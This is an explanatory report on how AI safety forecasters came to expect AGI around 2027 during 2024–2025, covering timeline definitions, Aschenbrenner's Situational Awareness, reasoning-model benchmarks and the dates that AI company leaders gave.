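# The 2024–2025 convergence of AI safety opinion on AGI near 2027, and the charge of groupthink

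## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Between June 2024 and mid-2025, many people in AI safety, a small field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, began to talk as if AGI would arrive around 2027. Critics accused them of groupthink. They argued that the agreement came from the group's wish for unanimity and its treatment of dissenters rather than from the evidence.

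People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date when a stated AI milestone arrives. The phrase "AGI by 2027" leaves out most of that distribution. Two people can use the phrase while disagreeing about what has to be built and how likely it is, and one may be assuming that no government intervenes while the other is not.

### Which milestone

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and the wording of the question can change forecasts by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had recently published on AI. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, as the AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. In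 *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that would stay human whatever machines can do, or that they may not have thought very carefully.

Forecasters who work on the question full time do not share a definition either. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this prediction as an official AGI timeline. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong records on current events, used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine and the human competing against it is in the top 5% and can consult experts. On Metaculus,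 a website that pools its users' forecasts, the main AGI question has four conditions, one of which involves robotics, so a machine with the intellectual abilities Anthropic described might fail on that condition alone. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

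The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term "AGI" in its technical work and forecasts narrower milestones instead. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started with the superhuman coder. The project later switched to the Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement, and added milestones for more capable systems.

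| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | With 5% of its computing budget, a company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
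| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

SC and AC concern programming inside an AI company. An AC could write all of a laboratory's code and still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that forecasters call research taste. SAR also covers that skill. TED-AI is the only one of the four that covers the work of lawyers and accountants. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the project means TED-AI when it uses the term "AGI". To make the idea measurable, the project asks whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

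The length of time between these milestones is disputed. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, simply added a year to his SC date to get his AGI date. In the project's later simulations, progress from SAR to superintelligence took months in some runs and stalled in others until more computing power became available.

Even a single forecaster's record can mix different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* presents the AGI medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named author of *AI 2027*, as one series starting in 2018. The 2018 entry is based on a question about human–machine parity, the November 2020 entry on a remark about the "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry on an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo may well have thought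 of these as close together, but they are different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, counts six kinds of event that people forecast when they discuss timelines, from the first system with a given ability to the death of everyone.

### Most likely, even odds, plausible

Two people who agree on a milestone can still misunderstand each other about the date if one means the modal year and the other means the median date. The modal year is the year a forecaster thinks most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. For AI forecasts the two are often years apart. The numbers below illustrate this with an invented forecast made at the start of 2025.

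| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 13% | 23% |
| 2028 | 11% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| Later | 50% | – |

The modal year in this forecast is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23%, so the forecaster would bet against it at odds of three to one. Her median is the end of 2030. She can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not come by then. Calling AGI in 2027 "plausible" would commit her to even less, since many people would use that word for a 5% chance.

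The gap arises because her yearly probabilities rise quickly to a peak and then trail off, with half of the total spread thinly over the years after 2030. Whether that half falls mostly in the 2030s or mostly in the 2080s affects neither the mode nor the median. The mode is also sensitive to small changes. Moving two percentage points from 2027 to 2028 would shift the modal year to 2028, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would still be 34% and the median would stay the same.

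In a note added to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer" (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland). When the AI Futures Project published a new model, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared the old mode with the new model's central date and reported the difference as a delay. By that method, the invented forecaster would appear to have pushed AGI back by three years when she had changed nothing. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. Its members had moved their dates later, but not by the amount the newspapers reported. The ambiguity remained in August 2026, when Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*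 (2026), that one could debate whether the scenario's dates stood for "the median or the mode or whatever".

A published date may also be a model's output or a person's adjustment of that output based on their own judgement. The project labels the adjusted figure "all-things-considered". Lifland's adjusted dates for full coding automation have tended to be later than his models' dates because he allows for undiscovered mistakes in the models.

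A date can be worth acting on even if it is only plausible. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Nobody would board it just because the experts hadn't reached a consensus. Somebody who holds the invented distribution could reasonably change jobs or give away money faster because of what might happen in 2027. An outsider watching a few hundred such people would see a community organised around 2027 and might conclude that its members expected AGI that year, even if most of them thought the date was more likely wrong than right.

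### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many of the best-known dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the superhuman coder assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption and "no government or self-imposed slowdown". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, also assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They urged such a slowdown in the same post.

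The condition attached to a forecast affects its probability. Suppose the invented table holds only if nobody slows AI down, and the forecaster gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would push AGI past 2027. Her overall chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is then 70% of 23%, or about 16%. She and a colleague who expects strict regulation may agree entirely about the technology and still publish different dates. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score, because if a slowdown does happen, we can't learn much about the forecast's quality from AGI not arriving on time.

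### Whose opinion, and how anyone can see it

"The AI safety community" has no formal membership, but here the term covers research nonprofits, such as the AI Futures Project, Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do; the safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the philanthropic funders who pay for much of the nonprofit work; and regular writers on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The community is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. The non-technical estimate is based on just 45 organisations. The figures leave out people who only read and comment.

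The same names recur in a field of that size. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, who is also one of the leaders of Samotsvety; Thomas Larsen, who had done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations; Romeo Dean, a former fellow of a policy institute; and the blogger Scott Alexander. More than 100 people gave them feedback. Because Lifland belongs to both groups, the Samotsvety and *AI 2027* forecasts are not independent of each other.

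Outsiders learn what the AI safety community thinks mostly from what individuals write and say. Posts and interviews are dated and attributed, so they can show who changed their mind and when. But they seldom specify which milestone or statistic a forecast refers to, and people who have nothing startling to report tend not to post. The community also closely follows what the heads of AI companies say. 80,000 Hours credits them with having the best view of the next generation of systems and with having been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they are also raising money and have usually been too optimistic.

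Scenarios are far more specific. They describe what happens month by month, so readers can check the early months against events. But a scenario follows one path out of many, and every added detail makes that exact path less likely. *AI 2027* also fixed a year in readers' minds with its title, though it gave that year well under even odds.

Forecasting platforms offer a fixed question, a running record and a full probability distribution, which posts and scenarios lack. At one point the community median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before late November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. A headline giving only 2032 would leave out that fourteen-year spread. The site's easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has shown a median of December 2026, and people quote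 both as the Metaculus date for AGI. Users choose which questions to answer, so AI enthusiasts probably have a large influence on the result. Under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), one commenter, Guy Raveh, dismissed such forecasts as no more reliable than chance. Another, Gabriel Mukobi, replied that they were rough averages of what informed people think, a poor basis for deference but useful for tracking how opinion changes. Mukobi's use of them suits this report because its subject is opinion.

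A survey researcher chooses whom to ask, which reduces self-selection, and can report how widely the answers vary. Grace's respondents came from across AI research, so they are a comparison group for the safety community rather than a sample of it. Surveys also go out of date quickly. In 2022 the respondents thought that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but by 2023 it arguably already could. In a 2022 tournament held before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters (people with proven records of forecasting political questions) gave a median 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s.

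### The shortening before 2024

Forecasts of AGI had already moved much earlier before 2024. Metaculus users put AGI about 50 years off in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. By March 2023 the figure was about ten years, and at the end of 2023 it was a decade or less. The forecasts did not move steadily in one direction. Greg Colbourn, commenting in April 2022 on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), pointed out that the date had gone from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. The date on the easier question also moved earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives it as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. Since users choose which questions to answer, some of the change may reflect who was answering. That cannot explain all of it, because other groups' forecasts moved in the same direction.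 Samotsvety's dates were considerably earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and between those two years the median in Grace's surveys for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

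## Situational Awareness and its case for 2027 (June 2024)

At the end of 2023 the main Metaculus forecast still put AGI as much as a decade away. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays in which he argued that 2027 was a realistic date for AGI.

Aschenbrenner, who is from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class in 2021. He worked at the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which worked on getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly disclosing internal information. He disputes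 the circumstances, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

Most of the series depends on when AGI arrives, and little of it would be urgent if AGI were thirty years off. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI researchers to improve AI so quickly that superintelligence would soon follow. He warned that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and he expected the US government to take over the work. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, if he was right, much of the existing effort to regulate AI companies was missing the point.

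### The sum

*Situational Awareness* makes its case for 2027 in the opening chapter, "I. From GPT-4 to AGI". Its method is to "count the OOMs" of effective compute, where an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation, effective compute grows by one OOM without any new chips.

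Training compute for the leading systems had grown roughly threefold a year for a decade and a half. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, imply that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 in 2023 as GPT-2 in 2019. Aschenbrenner thought another hundredfold increase was very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought a thousandfold increase was plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

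Algorithmic efficiency had also improved by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The best data cover 2012 to 2021 and come from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | His estimate for the four years after GPT-4 | Yearly trend times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
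| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 | 2 OOMs |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 | 4 OOMs |
| "Unhobbling" | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent | No figure |

The yearly trends give four OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner's best guess is five, a factor of 100,000. If two of those five come from algorithms, three must come from compute, which would require the $100 billion cluster he calls plausible, not just the cheaper one he calls very likely. He describes the period as four years and compares it with an earlier jump that took about four, although counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives four years and nine months, or nearly five OOMs at one a year.

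The missing OOM matters because he wants to show that the next jump will be as big as the last one. By his figures, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took at least 4.5 OOMs. Four OOMs is a little short of that, and three, the bottom of his range, is well short. The earlier jump also included a one-off leap in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to filling a data centre. Without another such leap, algorithms have to supply a larger share of the growth, and outsiders can't measure algorithmic progress as well as they can measure compute.

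By 2024 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their algorithmic efficiencies, so Aschenbrenner used prices as a further clue. He estimated that the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, had fallen nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. (His footnote gives two steps, a 20-fold fall and a 30-fold fall, which multiply to 600.) This is the cost of running a model, and he acknowledges that it may not track the cost of training one. Prices can also fall because chips improve or because a company accepts a thinner margin.

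Still, this extrapolation is the strongest part of the argument, because the trends had held for years and Aschenbrenner used public estimates of them. A sceptic could accept four orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute by 2027 but reject every later step in the argument.

### From preschool to the laboratory

Aschenbrenner uses a comparison with children to translate growth in effective compute into a forecast of what models will be able to do. GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, was roughly a preschooler. GPT-3 was an elementary school pupil. GPT-4, which could write code and beat most high-school students on standardised tests, was a smart high-schooler. He reasons that if about five orders of magnitude of effective compute produced that much progress, another five should produce models that outperform people with PhDs, and that such models could do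 the work of an AI researcher.

This argument rests partly on real measurements. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as effective compute rises, and OpenAI reported smooth improvement on coding problems over six OOMs of compute. Forecasters can use such curves to predict the next model's score on a particular test reasonably well, but none of the curves measures ability in years of schooling. The rule that equal numbers of OOMs produce equal gains in schooling comes from a single period, 2019 to 2023, and from an impression of what each model was like to use. Aschenbrenner calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but still considers them informative.

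The day after *Situational Awareness* was published, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objected in *AGI by 2027?* that GPT-4 was not equivalent to a smart high-schooler at all. He wrote that it did some things better, some worse and very few reliably. Even if it had a robot body, he would not have hired it for most teenagers' jobs, such as working in a restaurant or a grocery store.

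Other critics objected to the charts. Aschenbrenner's main chart shows OOMs of effective compute rising over the years, with school ages marked alongside. Critics complained that "OOM" had become a nebulous unit that variously stood for computation, better algorithms and ability. The complaint is unfair for computation, since one can count a computer's operations. Algorithmic efficiency has a definition too, though the number depends on which test one holds constant. The complaint is right about ability, because nobody has a unit of ability in which GPT-4 is as far above GPT-2 as an AI researcher is above GPT-4. A reader who sees the school ages beside a straight line may well think that somebody has measured ability in such a unit.

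Another objection is that comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler leaves out the child's most impressive trait, her ability to learn. She may become a researcher within twenty years, but GPT-2 will not improve. A mostly sympathetic account in The New Atlantis raises a related worry, that Aschenbrenner had narrowed "general intelligence" to success on things like exams and software problems.

Aschenbrenner concedes that GPT-4 is uneven and has no long-term memory, but he attributes most of its failures to raw intelligence being "hobbled" rather than missing. That explanation could fit almost any failure, so it's hard to think of a test GPT-4 could have failed in 2024 that would have counted against comparing it to a high-schooler.

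### Unhobbling

"Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let people get more out of a model without a larger training run. Someone who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came into her head would do badly however clever she was, and until recently people used language models that way. He estimated that prompting models to write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, improved their performance on maths and reasoning problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. On a set of tasks from METR, the bare GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. With the further training it had at release, it succeeded 20% of the time, and with still better training, tools and supporting software, nearly 40%.

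Unhobbling had worked before, and people had measured the gains on some benchmarks. Predicting what would work next required judgement. Aschenbrenner named three changes that he thought would turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker". The model would get the background knowledge that a new employee picks up in the first month, learn to operate a computer as a person does, and be able to think about one problem for a long time.

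He attached numbers only to the last of these. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a fragment of one), he estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes, or some hundreds of tokens. Months of work would take millions of tokens, about four OOMs more. He estimated the benefit using a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for one OOM less training. If language models behaved in the same way, four OOMs of thinking would be equivalent to about three OOMs of training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is a large assumption, because the rules of Hex settle who has won, and most of what a researcher does in a month has no such test. He was early on the general direction, though, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later.

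### The data wall

The objection Aschenbrenner takes most seriously is that laboratories are running out of internet text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of much of the internet contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Laboratories can train on the same text several times, but research suggested that they gain almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. He writes that without a new idea, progress would plateau however much the companies spent.

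He replies that they would probably find one. Models skim a textbook once, while a student stops, argues with friends and tries the exercises until the material makes sense, so models ought to be able to learn more from the same pages. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also reports that people in the industry were optimistic, and he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessing on a podcast that data would not be a blocker. Because the relevant research was secret, a reader in June 2024 had to rely on the student analogy, the AlphaGo precedent and the word of people who were raising money to build the systems.

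Aschenbrenner acknowledges how much depends on this. He writes that there is a "very real chance" progress will stall, and that a solution could equally make it faster than the trend.

### How strong the claim was

The forecast therefore holds only if the OOMs arrive, they increase ability about as much as before, and unhobbling turns that ability into a worker. Someone who gave each of these a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole forecast a 34% chance. That would justify the claim at the top of the chapter that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", but not the later claim that "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

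Situational Awareness contains both sentences and a third position, which Aschenbrenner sets out in an addendum. He used to spread his forecast over many decades, because favouring the present one seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be about how many OOMs AGI requires, not how many years. He argues that the world was passing through OOMs at an exceptional rate, which would have to slow after the early 2030s, when spending on chips would approach the limit of what the economy could support. If AGI needs some unknown number of OOMs within reach, it will most likely come before that slowdown. He concludes that the modal year for AGI should be around the end of the decade, and that people can reasonably disagree about the median. This is a better argument than the one about schoolchildren, because it doesn't require anybody to know how clever GPT-4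 is. However, it supports a forecast of "this decade" rather than 2027 specifically, which is the year readers remembered.

The definition of AGI in *Situational Awareness* also shifts a little. In one place it means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. In another it means a system that could automate basically all remote jobs, which is a much higher bar. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to quickly remove the obstacles between the first and the second. Someone who doubts this could accept his date for the automated researcher but reject it for the automated remote worker.

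### The few hundred

Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in his introduction that perhaps "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had situational awareness. He said that others had derided them as crazy a few years earlier, but that they had trusted the trend lines and been right about the recent advances. He left open whether they were also right about the next few years.

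An outsider has decent reasons to defer to such people. They had seen unpublished experiments, including some on the data problem, where the public evidence was thinnest, and they had a track record. When the MATH benchmark appeared in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it and professional forecasters expected slow progress, but within about a year models were solving 50%.

But the same description gives an outsider reasons to discount their agreement. People who think larger models will lead to AGI are more likely to take jobs at companies building them, so the laboratories would be full of believers whether or not the belief was true. Many of them also stood to become rich if investors agreed. And if several hundred people hold a view because they all trust the same trend lines, they have only one argument between them.

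The phrase "situational awareness" implies that people who don't expect AGI soon lack it, and that sceptics disagree because they haven't looked. Some critics compared this to a conspiracy theory, in which an enlightened few see what a sleeping public does not. The comparison is a bit harsh, since the author published his calculations and told readers that seeing what was coming "isn't actually that hard". Readers could check the compute trend themselves, but they mostly had to take somebody's word on data and unhobbling, where the forecast was weakest.

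### Readers and investors

The essay spread quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* listed ten takeaways and called it a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at Stanford that September (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of college lecture slides from that November, lists the chapters of the series and covers the first in detail. The Straits Times reports that the essay gained traction among investors, researchers and policymakers in Silicon Valley and Washington.

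This evidence shows that Situational Awareness drew attention, but not how many people changed their predicted dates for AGI. Aschenbrenner's view was not the usual one in the industry in June 2024. Axios cited its managing editor, Scott Rosenberg, as saying that most experts did not expect AGI to develop out of existing language models.

Axios also warned that Aschenbrenner was "not a disinterested party", because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The firm, Situational Awareness LP, says on its website that it was founded in September 2024 and that it believes AI will be the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Investors who expected AGI by 2027 had a reason to give him their money, and he would profit if others came to agree and bid up the shares he held. But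 he also staked his career on the forecast, which is some evidence that he believed it.

The fund's results are weak evidence of whether he was right, because it had borrowed to enlarge its bets and a bad month could nearly ruin it without any new evidence about AGI. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then, after heavy losses in a fall in AI shares, sold most of its listed holdings to the hedge fund Citadel in July, as CNA's *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout* reported. By November 2026 he was discussing a relaunch, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). The fund still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, which had told the US government to expect powerful AI by early 2027.

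## Reasoning models and the dates company leaders gave (September 2024 to March 2025)

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to get past the data wall but could not say how. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which improved through a kind of training that did not depend on finding more text. In December the company announced o3, and many people concluded from its scores that AGI was closer than they had thought. Over the same months the heads of the leading AI companies gave dates in public, and journalists reported them, often without the qualifications.

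### Learning from right answers

Until then, most of a language model's ability had come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the lines of reasoning that ended in a correct answer more likely. Maths and programming suit this method because a computer can compare a number with the right one or run a program against tests, so nobody has to write out solutions or mark the model's attempts.

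OpenAI kept its exact method secret. A contemporary analysis, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, concluded that the company had trained new models on long chains of reasoning with a lot of reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores comparable to o1's, and published a method that rewarded correct answers in maths and code. This made it hard to dismiss o1 as something only OpenAI could build.

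OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. But it also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", which mattered to people worried that a shortage of text would limit pretraining.

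The timing added to the effect. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than the laboratories had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Windows Central said the reported cause was a lack of high-quality training material. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, "There is no wall". The reports gave people who had accepted Aschenbrenner's calculation a reason to expect AGI later. In December o3 gave them a reason to return to their earlier date, though there were not yet years of data on the new method, as there were on pretraining.

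### The o3 scores

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it. Three of its results made a particular impression.

| Test | Earlier result | o3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (unfamiliar visual puzzles) | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | About 2% | About 25% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,673 (o1, September) | 2,727 |

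François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system could work out a new rule from a few examples. He had long argued that language models could not do this, and their scores supported him, rising only from 0% to 5% in four years. He called the o3 result a genuine breakthrough in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. His change of mind is better evidence than an enthusiast's praise would be, because he had been sceptical and the test was his own.

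Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Based on early tests, he expected that a harder version of the benchmark might reduce o3's score to below 30%, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. o3's higher score took 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a retail cost that ARC Prize later put at $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. A large ensemble of programs from a public competition that used little computing power could also score 81% on a private set of the puzzles, so a high score did not require anything like general intelligence.

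FrontierMath impressed mathematicians because Epoch AI had commissioned new problems that no model could have seen in its training text. However, about a quarter of them were at the level of undergraduate work or school olympiads, so a score of 25% didn't necessarily mean o3 could solve research problems. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned only after the o3 announcement. OpenAI said it had not trained on this material. The Codeforces rating would have put o3 among roughly the top 200 human competitors, but OpenAI ran that test itself.

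The o3 model released to the public in April 2025 also differed from the December preview used in these tests, as OpenAI confirmed when ARC Prize tested o3 again. In Epoch AI's own test on FrontierMath, the released version scored about 10%, though with a different set of problems and probably much less computation. People who shortened their timelines over Christmas did so because of a system that they could not use and that almost nobody would have paid to run.

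### From maths to other work

For AGI to arrive by 2027, the new training had to help with far more than maths and code. Most jobs involve work, such as legal strategy, that has no set of correct answers to check against and can't be tested thousands of times a day. Many people inferred that a model that had learned to reason about checkable problems would also apply that skill to problems that couldn't be checked.

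They had some grounds for this. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to break problems into steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches, which are useful skills in almost any intellectual work. The model beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Pretraining had already produced abilities that nobody had specifically trained for. A forecaster who expected AI to automate AI research also needed to assume less generalisation, because much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers would then make it possible to automate other jobs.

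The same OpenAI announcement contained evidence against broad generalisation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 was the first model to beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited. GPT-4o had scored nearly the same in physics and biology, but o1 improved on it by very different amounts in the two subjects.

| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in percentage points |
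|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

This is probably because a model can calculate its way to many answers in physics, while biology depends more on recalling facts. When people compared answers to open-ended prompts, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing and language tasks.

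OpenAI's attempt at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, shows how much a grader can help a model. With the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The contest's tests could identify the good programs among thousands of bad ones, but an employer without such tests would have to read the programs to find a good one.

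Chollet guessed that o3 relied on a second model to judge its reasoning where no such test existed, and suspected that this second model might make mistakes on unfamiliar material. At the start of 2025 it was reasonable to expect some generalisation, but no published result showed there would be enough for AGI. Some forecasters later moved their dates back, partly because of doubts about this.

### What the leaders said

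In September 2024, Altman wrote in his essay "The Intelligence Age" that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Altman, 2025). *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, described the good that "powerful AI" might do, and he returned to the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Anthropic (2025) sent its AI policy recommendations to the White House on 6 March and put a summary on its website. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his dates in interviews and press briefings.

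| Date | Speaker and occasion | Milestone | Date given | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Possible, but may take longer |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer |
| January 2025 | Altman, *Reflections* | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None | – |
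| January 2025 | Altman, Bloomberg interview | AGI | During the presidential term ending in January 2029 | Probably |
| January 2025 | Amodei, Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2027 or not a great deal later | Did not know whether it would be 2027 |
| January 2025 | Hassabis, podcast interview | AGI: all the cognitive abilities that people have | Three to five years, so 2028 to 2030 | Probably |
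| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI: matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, same submission | The same | During the administration, so by January 2029 | None |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | The same | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| March 2025 | Hassabis, London briefing | Systems beginning to move towards AGI | Five to ten years | The abilities would appear gradually |

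Only Anthropic and its chief executive named 2027. Altman's few thousand days would end in March 2030 if he meant two thousand, or December 2032 if three thousand. *Reflections* gives no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. The closest it comes is a prediction that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Hassabis put AGI in 2028 at the earliest.

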